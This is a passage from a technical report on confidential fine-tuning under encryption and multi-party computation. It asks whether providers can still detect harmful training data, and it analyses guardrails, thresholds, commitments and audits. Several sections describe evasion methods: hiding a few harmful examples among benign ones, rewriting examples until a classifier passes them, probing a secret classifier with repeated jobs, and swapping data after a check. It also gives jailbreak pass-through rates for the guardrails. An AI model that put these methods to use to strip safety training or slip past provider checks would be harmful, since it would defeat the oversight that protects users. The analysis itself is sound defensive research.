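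The design allows the provider to learn only the public model, the training settings, the number of tokens in each example and the position of its mask. The mask is a blank that RoBERTa fills in to give its answer. To classify a film review, for instance, the customer adds "It was" and a blank, and the model scores one word for each label.

Suppose the provider has an efficient test, T, that reads its view of a training run and flags suspicious ones. For a given dataset, let p be the probability that T flags the real view, and q the probability that it flags the imitation. If p and q differed noticeably, T would be a way to distinguish the two, and the definition says that no such way exists. So

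|p − q| ≤ ε,

where ε is too small to matter. This holds for every dataset, harmful or honest.

But the simulator uses only the two adapters and the leakage to produce the imitation, so running T on it tests only those inputs. If T catches 90 percent of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest ones, the provider could discard every message from the protocol, run the simulator, and get the same two rates to within ε. The provider therefore learns nothing from the messages beyond what it can already learn from the adapters, the lengths and the mask positions.

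Xie and colleagues prove that VeilTune meets the definition by describing such a simulator. Every multiplication or comparison gives the provider a fresh share, which is a uniformly random number whatever the data was, so the simulator draws random numbers. The order and size of the operations depend only on the leakage, so the pattern of traffic reveals nothing more. The last message is the customer's share of the final adapter, which the simulator can calculate from the adapter and the provider's share without seeing any training examples. In arithmetic modulo 10, for example, if one number in the final adapter is 5 and the provider's share of it is 8, the customer's share must be 7, because 8 + 7 is 15, or 5 modulo 10.

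The lengths and mask positions are poor evidence of misuse. They might show that a customer who claims to be uploading discharge notes is really uploading ten short questions, but a customer who expects such a test can choose examples of a more plausible length. Xie and colleagues point out that the parties can also hide the lengths by padding every example to a fixed size. The adapter is the remaining source of evidence. The argument does not limit what a provider can learn from it, and a model trained on harmful examples may well reveal them in its answers.

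With encryption under the customer's key, the provider does not get even that. In Rho and colleagues' design, the provider sees only ciphertexts and what it already knew, so any efficient test flags a harmful dataset and an honest one of the same size with the same probability, again to within ε. A test that accepts 98 percent of honest customers therefore also accepts about 98 percent of attackers. The same is true of *SecP-Tuning* as long as the provider controls only one of the two servers.

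These arguments assume that the provider follows the protocol and that nobody breaks the cryptography. They also cover only what the provider learns from the protocol itself. The provider may still know who the customer is, how they paid and what they said they wanted, and it can use that information in its decisions.

### If the base model is public anyway

Anyone can download a public model and fine-tune it on ten harmful examples using their own hardware, without a provider that could refuse. This might suggest that a provider gives up no protection against misuse by fine-tuning such a model on data it cannot see.

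Frery and colleagues ran the provider's side of Zama's protocol on a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The weights of their model, Llama-3.2-1B, take up roughly 2.5 gigabytes at ordinary precision, so the laptop's owner could probably have tuned the model directly, and far faster. For larger public models, an attacker can rent the hardware and so has little reason to choose a slow, confidential service.

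If the provider never sees the data, the adapter or the answers, it cannot tell whether its computers are helping to build a tool for crime. It can enforce its terms of use only against customers whom somebody else reports. It is debatable whether this matters as much to the world as to the company, since the attacker has other options.

Encryption can also deprive honest customers of a useful warning. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as an insurer's letters, can weaken a model's refusals, and a provider that can test the tuned model can tell the insurer if this has happened. If encryption prevents the provider from testing the model, the insurer gets no warning and may not think to run the test itself.

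The objection does not hold for VeilTune, even though its base model is public. The provider deploys the finished adapter, perhaps to thousands of its own users, and the party that supplied the data may never use it. A hostile supplier could include examples that teach a classifier to let certain messages through, which could affect all of those users, while the same training at home would affect only the supplier's own copy. The provider's starting adapter may also be secret and already trained, in which case the supplier could not reproduce the result at home.

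When the base model is secret, as in *SecP-Tuning*, attackers cannot download it, so a fine-tuning service that cannot see the training data would give them something they could not get on their own.

### How far the experiments go

VeilTune's main results are for RoBERTa-large trained on 16 examples per class, or 32 examples in total for SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Training took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of communication per party on a fast local network, and 27.7 hours on a simulated long-distance connection. These figures exclude preparing the random numbers, which adds about a quarter to the communication.

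For the same task, *SecP-Tuning* reported 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes for its own method, and 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes for training all the weights in MPC. Xie and colleagues copied these figures instead of rerunning the systems on their own machines, so the speed-up of 3.5 times is approximate. *SecP-Tuning* was slightly more accurate on SST-2, at 88.1 percent against 86.4, but VeilTune was 5.3 points more accurate on average over four tasks.

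VeilTune needs much more time and other resources to train on longer texts. Yelp reviews average 100 tokens, compared with 17 for SST-2, and training on 32 Yelp reviews took 11.8 hours and 20.5 terabytes. Longer texts also cause more rounding failures in VeilTune's arithmetic. The protocol detects and discards the affected training steps without revealing which they were. It discarded about 10 percent of the steps on SST-2 and about half on Yelp, where accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with ordinary training. A hospital's discharge notes may be several times longer than a Yelp review, and the experiments do not show how well VeilTune would work on them.

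Fully encrypted training has so far used even smaller models. Rho and colleagues trained a two-layer model in the style of BERT, a relative of RoBERTa. On eight graphics cards, one pass through the training data took from about 7 hours for a small task to 202 hours for the largest. In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the same architecture and improved the arithmetic on ciphertexts. They report that training on a batch of 16 examples took 650 seconds, compared with 5,238 seconds for the earlier method.

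FELID's improvement over Rho and colleagues' original system may be much smaller than eightfold. The eightfold figure compares FELID, which takes about 41 seconds per example on a data-centre card, with Zhang and colleagues' own version of the earlier method, which took about 327 seconds. They rebuilt that method with another encryption library because Rho and colleagues had used a proprietary one. Rho and colleagues had reported 61 seconds, apparently also for one example, on a consumer graphics card.

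The experiments with MPC and fully encrypted training used RoBERTa and BERT, which classify text and fill in missing words. These models are not trained to refuse requests, so the experiments do not demonstrate an attacker secretly removing a chatbot's safeguards. However, nothing in the cryptography would prevent this on a model that generates text.

Frery and colleagues timed one encrypted training step of Llama-3.2-1B, a model that generates text. The step covered 16 tokens and took 57 minutes and 38 seconds, or about 216 seconds per token. They also ran five steps both with and without encryption, and the errors were almost identical. Their full runs of 2,500 steps applied the coarse rounding of numbers that encryption requires, but not the encryption itself, and the rounding did almost no harm. This is decent evidence that a full encrypted run would work, but they did not complete one.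 At the measured speed, 2,500 steps of just 16 tokens each would take 100 days on their laptop graphics card.

Shi and colleagues used split learning to tune OPT-6.7B, the largest model in any of these experiments. Their method does not use encryption, and the provider could still recover part of the text.

The slowness of training on encrypted data is weak protection for providers, because it hinders honest customers more than attackers. Suppose an attacker has ten examples of 100 tokens each. At 216 seconds per token, one pass through them would take two and a half days on a single card. An insurer with 2,000 letters of 300 tokens each would need 1,500 days, or more than four years. More cards and better software would speed up both jobs, but an attack on a model's safeguards needs so little data that it will become practical long before most honest uses do.

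### Which of today's checks survive

The provider can vet customers and impose terms of use in all four designs, so the table covers only other checks. It also leaves out checks inside the protocol itself, such as a classifier that runs on the shares, which are possible but require extra computation.

| Design | Base model | Who ends up with the adapter | Data check | Model check | Output filters and abuse monitoring | Can the provider withhold the tuned model? |
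|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service, such as Azure's | Secret | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frery and colleagues (Zama) | Public | Customer | No | No | No | No |
| Rho and colleagues | Stays on the provider's servers, and may be public | Provider, but encrypted under the customer's key | No | No, because the answers are encrypted | No | Yes, unless the customer obtains the encrypted adapter and the base model is public |
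| *SecP-Tuning* | Secret, split between two servers | Customer, as a tuned prompt | No | No | No | Yes, by refusing to run the base model |
| VeilTune | Public | Provider | No, apart from lengths and mask positions | Yes | Yes, if people use the model without encryption | Yes |

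## Checking the training data inside the protocol

Encryption stops people at the provider from reading a customer's examples, but a program can still process them. In the 1980s Andrew Yao, and then Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, showed that MPC can compute any function that an ordinary computer can compute efficiently. A computer's operations on bits can all be built from addition and multiplication modulo 2. For example, multiplying two bits gives AND, and adding 1 to a bit flips it. Parties that can add and multiply shares can therefore run any program on them, including one that labels text as harmful or harmless. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows any such program to run on encrypted data.

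With a data check, the parties agree beforehand that the provider will also learn a verdict on the data. The protocol still hides everything it would hide without the check.

### One verdict for the whole dataset

Suppose the insurer wants to tune a model on 1,000 letters and replies. With secret sharing, a data check could run as follows:

1. The customer splits each example into shares and sends the provider one share of each.
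2. The parties run a harm classifier on the shares. This gives example i a score sᵢ, which is also in shares.
3. They compare each score with a threshold τ. The result hᵢ is 1 if sᵢ > τ and 0 otherwise, and it stays in shares too.
4. Each party adds up its shares of all the hᵢ, which gives the parties shares of H, the number of hits.
5. They compare H with a limit k and open only the outcome, a single bit: accept if H < k, reject otherwise.

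The provider does not learn the scores, the number of hits or which letters caused them. Running the classifier accounts for almost all the work. According to Xie and colleagues, a full-precision comparison in VeilTune requires 432 bytes per party, so each party would need less than half a megabyte for the 1,001 comparisons here.

The last step is a weak point because a malicious customer could alter its share before the parties open the verdict, turning a rejection into an acceptance. VeilTune's security proof does not cover this attack because it assumes semi-honest parties, and a customer who wants to remove a model's safeguards has little reason to follow the protocol. Protocols with malicious security would prevent the attack by attaching a tag to each share that its holder cannot forge. The provider also has to stop the customer from swapping the data after the check, which takes further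 cryptography.

### Acting on a verdict that nobody sees

The parties can instead keep every hᵢ secret and use it to drop flagged examples from training. They multiply each example's gradient by 1 − hᵢ, so a flagged example contributes zero. This adds little overhead because they can do the multiplication on the error in the model's output. Backpropagation starts from that error and multiplies it by other numbers on its way back through the layers, so zeroing it removes the example from the whole update.

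VeilTune already discards training steps spoiled by rounding failures in this way. Xie and colleagues compute a secret bit o, which is 1 if the step looks sound, and replace each adapter weight w by

w + o(w′ − w),

where w′ is the weight after the proposed update. If o is 0, w stays as it was, and the parties never open o. A harm filter would take the bit from a classifier and apply it to single examples instead of whole steps.

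With silent dropping, an honest customer with three wrongly flagged letters loses only those letters, and the job still runs. But the provider never finds out that another customer submitted 900 harmful examples out of 1,000, so it cannot ban that customer, and any harmful examples the classifier missed are still used in training. Silent dropping could also ruin honest work. Ayala's organisation, whose job failed on Azure because its classifier's training data contained violence, would get a classifier trained without the violent examples and would receive no explanation.

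If the data is encrypted under the customer's key, as in Rho and colleagues' design, the provider cannot decrypt the verdict, and a dishonest customer would lie about it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, solve this problem for encrypted chat. The provider runs a guardrail, a program that screens conversations with a model, on the encrypted prompt and obtains an encrypted bit g, which is 1 for safe and 0 for harmful. It then returns

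gY + (1 − g)R + noise,

where Y is the model's answer and R is a stock refusal, both encoded as lists of numbers. The customer decrypts whichever of the two the bit selects, and the provider never learns which it was.

The noise is necessary because this kind of homomorphic encryption works with approximate numbers. If g comes out as 0.01 instead of 0, a hundredth of the forbidden answer remains in the result, and the customer can recover the answer from it. Min and colleagues therefore add random noise that is large enough to hide the remainder when g is close to 0 and shrinks to almost nothing when g is close to 1.

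The same formula could control a tuned model. The provider would multiply the encrypted LoRA matrix B by g. If g is 0, BA is also 0, and the customer is left with the base model. If the customer receives the adapter, the provider would need to add noise here too, because when g is 0.01, for example, the customer could recover the full adapter by multiplying it by 100.

### Classifiers that already run under encryption

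Researchers have built such classifiers, mostly for messages and prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Personal Text Messages with Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Reich, Todoki and colleagues, 2019) detected hate speech against women and immigrants with logistic regression and tree ensembles, two fairly simple kinds of classifier. Beyond the result, the application learned nothing about the text and the writer learned nothing about the classifier. Accuracy did not suffer.

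Min and colleagues used homomorphic encryption to run three much larger guardrails for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3-8B is a separate language model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. JBShield compares the protected model's internal state with stored directions for toxic prompts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and compares the resulting gradient with those of known unsafe prompts. The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as the unencrypted versions on 99.7 percent of prompts.

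| Guardrail | Attack prompts it let through, average of six kinds | Harmless prompts it rejected | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 38.7% | 1.83% | About 140 GiB |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 0.17% | About 110 GiB |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 0.06% | About 5 GiB |

Most attack prompts that got past a guardrail failed anyway, because the protected model refused them. Even with no guardrail, only 11.0 percent of attacks succeeded on average, and Llama Guard reduced this to 7.1 percent. Training has no comparable refusal step, so any harmful example that a data check misses is used.

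On two large graphics cards, the guardrails did not delay the answer, because generating 200 tokens under encryption took longer than checking the prompt. A data check would delay training if the provider wants the verdict first. GradSafe may still suit fine-tuning, since a training step already computes similar gradients for pairs of prompts and replies, but Min and colleagues tested it only on prompts.

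The closest example of a system that scores whole training sets is *SelectFormer* (Ouyang, Lin and Ji, 2023), which lets a buyer pick the most useful examples from a seller's dataset before paying for them. The parties run a model on each example in MPC and rank the examples by the model's uncertainty. For 42,000 film-review snippets, running the buyer's full model would have taken 3,740 hours, or more than five minutes per snippet. *SelectFormer* cut this to around 20 hours, or less than two seconds per snippet, and a model trained on the chosen examples was about as accurate.

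Most of the saving came from replacing functions that are slow in MPC, such as softmax, with very small neural networks. The parties also worked in phases, using a tiny model to discard most of the examples and a larger one to rank the rest. This took 33 to 61 percent less time than using the larger model throughout.

A harm check could use the same kind of sieve, but with some loss of privacy. Both parties must know which examples a small model has cleared in order to save work on them, so the provider would learn which letters looked suspicious. Ouyang and colleagues also train their small models on a random sample that the buyer purchases and reads, which a hospital would refuse to provide. The provider could train them on public examples of harmful and harmless text instead. An attacker would also write examples that the small model clears, while the sellers in Ouyang and colleagues'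 study were not trying to fool the sieve.

### What it would cost to check 1,000 examples

VeilTune allows a rough estimate. Xie and colleagues found that, with batches of 32 examples, the forward pass through the last eight blocks of RoBERTa-large took 19.7 GB of traffic per party for film-review snippets averaging 17 tokens, and 116.4 GB for Yelp reviews averaging 100 tokens.

A harm classifier of the same size would have to run all 24 blocks inside the protocol. VeilTune lets the customer run the first 16 alone, but a dishonest customer could run them on a harmless letter and submit the result in place of the harmful letter's. The estimates below multiply the measurements by three, to account for running 24 blocks inside the protocol instead of eight, and divide by 32. They assume that the classifier's weights are public, which lets the parties multiply by those weights without exchanging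 messages.

| Estimate | 17 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic per example | 1.8 GB | 11 GB |
| Time per example, local network | 4 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Time per example, long-distance connection | 47 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 examples, local network | 1.8 TB and just over an hour | 11 TB and 6 hours |
| 1,000 examples, long-distance connection | 1.8 TB and 13 hours | 11 TB and 66 hours |

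These figures are probably too low because they leave out the preparation of random numbers and the overhead of malicious security. VeilTune also skips part of the last block, so tripling its measurements slightly understates the total for 24 blocks. The figures for a classifier as large as Llama Guard would be several times higher.

Traffic grows faster than text length, because the attention layers compare every token with every other. On the same assumptions, a 500-token discharge note would need about ten times the traffic of a 100-token review, and checking 1,000 such notes would take about 60 hours on a local network.

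How much the check adds relative to training depends on how many times training goes through the data. VeilTune went through its 32 Yelp reviews 150 times in 11.8 hours, and checking them once would add about 11 minutes. An ordinary fine-tuning job goes through its data only a few times. Three passes through the same reviews would generate about 411 GB of traffic in VeilTune, and the check would add 349 GB, nearly doubling the total.

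### A cheaper score from the model's own activations

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, propose a filter called SAFT that needs no separate classifier. It takes a list of numbers zᵢ from inside the model for each example and subtracts the average over the dataset. It then finds v, the direction along which the examples vary most, and gives each example the score

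sᵢ = ⟨zᵢ, v⟩²,

which is large if the example lies far from the average in that direction. SAFT removes examples whose score is above a threshold. This works if harmful text is what makes the dataset vary most.

Computing the score on shares would take little computation. It needs one multiplication for each number in zᵢ and a final squaring, and the parties can find v by repeated matrix multiplication. Most of the computation would go into zᵢ. Choi and colleagues got the best results from the middle layers of Llama-2, so the parties would need roughly half a forward pass. In VeilTune they could skip this step, because the customer already submits shares of the output of block 16, and the check would use the same numbers as the training.

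The score is too inaccurate for providers to use in rejecting customers, because they would also turn away honest ones. In a dataset of 3,000 examples, 900 of them harmful, SAFT caught 59 percent of the harmful examples, and 54 percent of the examples it flagged were harmful. It therefore caught about 530 harmful examples but also flagged about 450 harmless ones, more than a fifth of all the harmless examples.

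SAFT is more useful for dropping examples silently. Without a filter, training on this dataset produced a model that gave harmful answers to 40.9 percent of test questions, and SAFT reduced this to 29.6 percent. Removing exactly the 900 examples labelled harmful gave 32.0 percent, so SAFT may also have removed some examples that were harmful despite being labelled harmless. The tuned models remained about as helpful as before.

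At least 10 percent of the examples in each of these datasets were harmful. If an attacker hides ten harmful examples among 1,000 harmless ones, the direction of greatest variation will probably be unrelated to harm. In a dataset that is entirely harmful, subtracting the average removes much of what the examples have in common, so the harmful examples may all look normal. A provider could avoid both problems by calculating v in advance from public examples. JBShield uses such fixed directions, but it let through most of the attacks in Min and colleagues' tests.

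### Testing the statistics of a hidden dataset

*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for organisations, such as banks, that want to train a model on their combined records. It tests whether each organisation's hidden training data has sensible statistics. For example, it can check that every age is below 200, or that the mix of ages and jobs matches a census.

Holmes is fast because each party calculates the statistics of its own data and proves in zero knowledge that they are correct. Checking an answer usually takes much less work than computing it in MPC, which Holmes uses only for the last few steps of tests that combine several parties' data. Two parties tested a total of 82,376 bank marketing records, each with 21 attributes, in 29 seconds. The system withstands malicious parties.

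The tests are too coarse to find a few harmful examples. Chang and colleagues changed values in a simulated dataset by one unit each and counted the changes needed to make each test fail. The most sensitive test failed when about 5 percent of the data was corrupt, and the others failed at about 10 and 13 percent. Larger changes would make the tests fail after fewer changes, but ten harmful examples among 1,000 are only 1 percent of the data. Text also has no columns like age or income to test.

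Simple tests can still enforce a format. If a customer says it is training a classifier, the parties could check that every reply in the dataset is one of a few permitted labels, such as "violent" or "not violent". This takes only comparisons and should produce no false alarms.

Holmes's approach could also work for a public harm classifier. The customer would run the classifier on readable data and prove that the verdict is correct, so the parties would not have to run it on shares.

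### Where to set the limit

If a single hit is enough to reject a dataset, even an excellent classifier will turn away most honest customers. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless examples. For 1,000 harmless examples, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With k set to 5, the provider would reject any dataset with five or more hits, including about one honest dataset in 270 if the classifier's errors are independent. Ten harmful examples among the 1,000 would almost certainly trigger a rejection if the classifier has a 90 percent chance of catching each one. If the attacker disguises them so that the classifier has only a 30 percent chance of catching each one, the provider would reject the dataset about 37 percent of the time.

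Real classifiers make more false alarms. Llama Guard rejected 1.83 percent of the harmless prompts in Min and colleagues' tests. At that rate, it would flag about 18 of 1,000 harmless examples. To reject only 0.4 percent of honest datasets, the provider would have to set k to about 31. A dataset with ten harmful examples would then pass about 70 percent of the time, even if Llama Guard caught all ten. Its false alarm rate on training examples may differ, but it would have to be much lower for the check to work.

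The limit k also has to depend on the number of examples, which the provider knows. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a dataset of ten examples should hardly ever produce two hits, so k can be 2. For 10,000 examples, k has to be about 20, so an attacker can include more harmful examples without being caught. Ten harmful examples probably do less damage in a dataset that large than in a small one, since Huang and colleagues found that models became more harmful as the harmful share of the data rose.

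The errors will not be independent, because a classifier that flags one letter about a fatal crash will probably flag similar letters too. Most insurers would then have fewer hits than the calculation predicts, while a life insurer might have hundreds and fail every time. A provider that tests its limit only on average data would not notice this.

### What a filter misses with or without encryption

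Running a filter inside a protocol doesn't make it better at recognising harm. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) hid malicious examples among conversations that users had contributed for fine-tuning. The best filter they tried missed most of these examples and had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1. F1 combines the share of malicious examples caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The examples were meant to make the model reveal other users' data, so the filters might do better against attempts to weaken refusals. But Davies and colleagues got harmless-looking data that introduced harmful behaviour past OpenAI's checks.

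Some researchers no longer rely on filtering. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence for the training stage, assumes that nobody can separate the harmful examples in a customer's dataset from the harmless ones.

Filters for prompts also have a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any program that writes sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a language model that a second, malicious program can prompt into producing harmful output. The malicious program runs about as fast as the harmless one, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the two programs' prompts.

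The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning messages that are quick to write but take a set amount of computation to open. Many cryptographers believe they can be built. The filter's designers may test prompts on the model beforehand, but the filter cannot use the model's weights. The theorem shows that such a model exists, which is much weaker than showing that every model has this problem. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way.

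To keep costs down, a confidential service tends to use filters much smaller than the model, and the theorem covers this situation. But the theorem is about the model's answer to the prompt that the filter has just read. A harmful training example changes the weights, and the harm appears later, in answers to other prompts. The theorem does not address whether a filter can predict that harm. A provider that owns the model can also use its weights, or pay for a filter as large as the model. So the theorem is a reason to be wary of small classifiers, but it does not show that data checks must fail.

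### A public classifier or a secret one

If the classifier is public, honest customers can run it on their own machines and fix their data before they pay for an expensive protocol. An attacker can do the same, and can rewrite harmful examples until they pass, without the provider knowing.

Keeping the classifier secret makes the attacker's work harder, but it also prevents the customer from checking what the classifier detects. In MPC, both parties know the sequence of operations, but the provider could choose any weights. It could submit a classifier that detects mentions of a lawsuit against the hospital, for example, and learn from the verdict whether the notes contain any. If they did, the hospital would think the notes had failed a test for harmful content.

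An independent body could inspect the classifier and publish a commitment to its weights, and the provider would then prove that it was using those weights. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a framework for auditing models trained on hidden data, which has a similar restriction. Arc can run almost any kind of audit in MPC, but only using functions from an agreed list. Lycklama and colleagues also warn that designers should choose these functions with care, because an audit's result can itself reveal private information.

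Secret weights also slow the check, because the parties must exchange messages to multiply by them. Most of the traffic in VeilTune comes from other functions, so this slowdown should not be the main consideration.

### What repeated verdicts reveal

On average, a single verdict reveals at most one bit about the data, and usually much less. If the check rejects 0.4 percent of honest datasets, the provider learns almost nothing when an honest customer passes, because it expected a pass. A rejection reveals about 8 bits but is rare, so the average is about 0.04 bits per honest job. That low average does not protect a customer whose rejection reveals something sensitive.

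The danger grows if the provider can keep asking new questions. Chang and colleagues give the example of a drug's average effectiveness in a private medical study. An organisation that should not know the figure could ask whether it is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until the answer is yes. If it could ask whether the figure is below some value, seven questions would be enough to distinguish 100 possibilities. Repeating a check reveals nothing new unless the classifier, the limit or the data changes.

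Chang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tests and allowing only those on a reviewed list. A fine-tuning service's contract could fix one classifier and one limit for a year. But a provider that found a serious flaw in the classifier would have to wait until the year ended or ask for the customer's consent to replace it.

The customer also learns from the verdicts. Suppose k is 5 and an attacker already has four examples that a secret classifier flags. The attacker can add a new example, submit all five as a dataset, and learn whether the classifier flags the new one. A provider can make this expensive by charging for rejected jobs, which Azure does not do, and slow by limiting how often a customer can try again.

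Silent dropping reveals no verdict to either party, but a customer who can use the tuned model may notice that it has not learned from certain examples and suspect that they were dropped.

### Appeals when nobody can read the data

When Azure rejects a dataset, it names the categories of harm it found. A confidential service could do this by opening one bit per category, but this would reveal up to four bits per job with four categories, and up to 13 with OpenAI's 13. Even if it knew the category, the customer might not know which of its 1,000 letters caused the problem.

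The parties could let only the customer see which examples were flagged. The insurer could then delete the flagged letters, or black out the names and show the letters to a human reviewer, with proof that these are the ones the classifier flagged. For a hospital, showing a reviewer even redacted records might be illegal without the patients' consent. An attacker would also learn exactly which examples to rewrite, so the provider might offer this option only to customers whose identity it has checked.

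If a customer appeals, a larger classifier could recheck the data inside the protocol. This would be slow, but only customers who appeal would face the delay. Lycklama and colleagues designed Arc for audits long after training, and it can identify a party that deliberately disrupts an audit. A larger classifier would help the insurer whose letters about car crashes were misclassified by a small one, but not Ayala's organisation, because its data did contain violence.

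For that customer, the purpose of the data matters more than its content. A provider could vet the organisation, as Amazon does before it relaxes its moderation settings, and then raise the limit. On its own, this would let a customer that lied about its purpose submit anything. The provider could also apply the format test, requiring every reply to be one of the permitted labels. The customer could then submit violent text to be labelled, but could not openly include replies that give instructions for violence. Vetting would still matter, because a determined attacker might find a harmful use for examples whose replies are only labels.

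## Proving that the checked data is the data used in training

A dishonest customer could pass the data check with 1,000 harmless letters and then submit ten harmful examples for training. Azure's customers cannot do this, because Azure scans the same file that it trains on. If a provider receives only shares of the data, it sees random numbers both times and cannot tell that the data has changed.

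SecP-Tuning, VeilTune and PriFFT do not prevent a customer from swapping the checked data for other data before training, because all three assume semi-honest parties, who use the same data throughout the protocol. That assumption probably holds for most hospitals, but not for a customer who wants to remove a model's safeguards.

### When the customer can swap the data

The customer can't swap the data after the check if the parties check and train on the same shares in a single run, using a protocol that is secure against malicious parties. The customer submits its data once and can then only try to alter its own shares. Many such protocols prevent this with tags. For example, suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101 and the parties hold shares of a secret key, 37, which neither of them knows. The data value 7 gets the tag 7 × 37 = 259, or 57 modulo 101, and the parties hold shares of the tag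 too. If the customer adds 1 to its share of the data, the value becomes 8, and the tag should now be 94. To fix the tag, the customer would have to add 37 to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know the key and has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing it. Real protocols use far larger numbers, so a guess is very unlikely to be right.

Rho and colleagues' encrypted training also rules out swapping the data after the check, because the provider can run both the classifier and the training on the same uploaded ciphertexts.

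Other arrangements are less safe. Lycklama and colleagues point out that keeping a large MPC system running for long periods is generally impractical, partly because the parties would have to store and refresh so many secret shares. A service might therefore run the check, discard the shares and ask the customer for new ones when training starts, which would let the customer send different data.

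The customer may also do part of the computation alone. In *SecP-Tuning*, the customer prepares a new input for each of up to 8,000 model runs, so checking a dataset beforehand gives little assurance about what the customer later submits. In VeilTune, the customer could run the first 16 blocks on text other than what passed the check, unless the classifier reads the output of block 16, as SAFT could.

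Alternatively, a VeilTune customer could prove in zero knowledge that it ran those blocks correctly on the checked text. It would need only one proof per example, because training never changes those blocks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes 21.8 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a smaller model than RoBERTa-large, on about 32 tokens. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 short examples would take about six hours. On a fast network, generating the proofs is probably slower than running the whole classifier in MPC, but it requires sending far less data, so it might be better over a long-distance connection.

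### Tying every set of shares to one commitment

The general remedy is to make the customer commit to its dataset at the start and prove that it uses that dataset every time. A job could run as follows:

1. The customer commits to the dataset and sends the provider the commitment.
2. The customer submits shares of the data, and the parties confirm that the shares match the commitment.
3. The parties run the harm classifier on the shares and open the verdict.
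4. When training starts, perhaps a week later, the customer submits new shares, and the parties confirm that these match the same commitment.
5. The parties train the adapter, commit to it and sign a receipt that contains both commitments and the verdict.

The hard part is comparing shares with a commitment without revealing the data. If the commitment is a hash, the parties can recompute the hash inside the protocol and check whether it matches. But hash functions apply a huge number of non-linear operations to their input, and each one requires the parties to exchange messages in MPC.

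Pedersen commitments are easier to handle in shares because adding two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. The parties can therefore combine the commitments to all the numbers in the dataset into one and check only the combined commitment. However, the method Lycklama and colleagues compare with theirs needs a separate commitment for every number, so larger datasets need more commitments.

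Arc, their own system, treats the dataset as a polynomial. If the data consists of the numbers x₁ to xₙ, the polynomial is

g(z) = x₁z + x₂z² + … + xₙzⁿ.

The customer commits to g with a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes the whole polynomial and lets the customer prove the value of g at a chosen point without revealing anything else about it. The customer then submits its shares, and the parties pick a random number β only after that. They calculate g(β) from the shares, and the customer proves the value of the committed polynomial at β. If the two values differ, the customer has changed the data.

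Suppose the arithmetic is again modulo 101, the data is 7, 2, 5 and β is 3. Then g(3) is 21 + 18 + 135 = 174, which is 73 modulo 101. If the customer submits shares of 7, 4, 5 instead, the result is 192, which is 91 modulo 101, and the customer cannot prove that the committed polynomial equals 91 at that point. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than n values of β, so the probability that a swap goes undetected is at most n divided by the modulus. Arc's modulus has more than 70 digits, so this probability is negligible even for millions of numbers.

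The value g(β) would reveal something about the data, so the customer hides it. Before the parties choose β, the customer commits to a random number ω and adds shares of it to the calculation. The parties open only

ρ = ω + g(β),

which looks random. If ω is 50, the honest customer's result is 123, or 22 modulo 101.

The parties know β, so each can calculate its share of ρ alone, using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. They exchange messages only to choose β and open ρ. Most of the computation goes into the proof, which the customer prepares on its own computer.

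### Arc's receipts and what they cost

Arc covers training, later use of the model, and audits. Lycklama and colleagues designed it for several organisations, such as banks, that train a model on their combined data. A fine-tuning service could also use it with a single customer. A data check would fit between matching the shares and starting training.

In the training phase, each organisation commits to its data, and the computers that run the protocol confirm that the shares match. They then train the model and commit to it and to the random choices made during training. These choices matter because a party that controls the order of the examples can influence the model without changing any of them. The computers jointly sign all the commitments, and each organisation checks that its own is included and signs too. The commitments and signatures form a receipt for the model's owner.

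When someone uses the model, Arc extends the receipt with commitments to the question and the answer. The user can later request an audit of that answer. For the audit, the organisations resubmit their data, the model's owner resubmits the model, and the audit's computers check everything against the receipt.

Lycklama and colleagues assume a malicious adversary who can control parties in every phase and change anything those parties send. They require at least one honest party among those that supply inputs or receive outputs, and at least one honest computing party in each phase that uses MPC. Some of the faster MPC protocols, including the three-party ones in their experiments, need an honest majority. A hospital and a provider that don't trust each other would therefore need either an independent third party or a slower two-party protocol.

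The table shows how long one pass through the training data took in MPC on a fast local network, and how much longer it took with each method of tying the data to commitments.

| Model | Training in MPC | Added by Arc | Added by hashing (SHA-3) | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 parameters | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Image network, 431,000 parameters | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
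| Image network, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT, 85 million parameters, 2,500 examples | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

For BERT, Arc was more than 10,000 times faster than Pedersen commitments and about 140 times faster than hashing. It added less than 0.2 percent to the training time, so a provider that can train in MPC can bind the data too. Arc's training receipt is 496 bytes, regardless of the size of the dataset or model. With Pedersen commitments, the receipt for a single answer from BERT would be 11 gigabytes.

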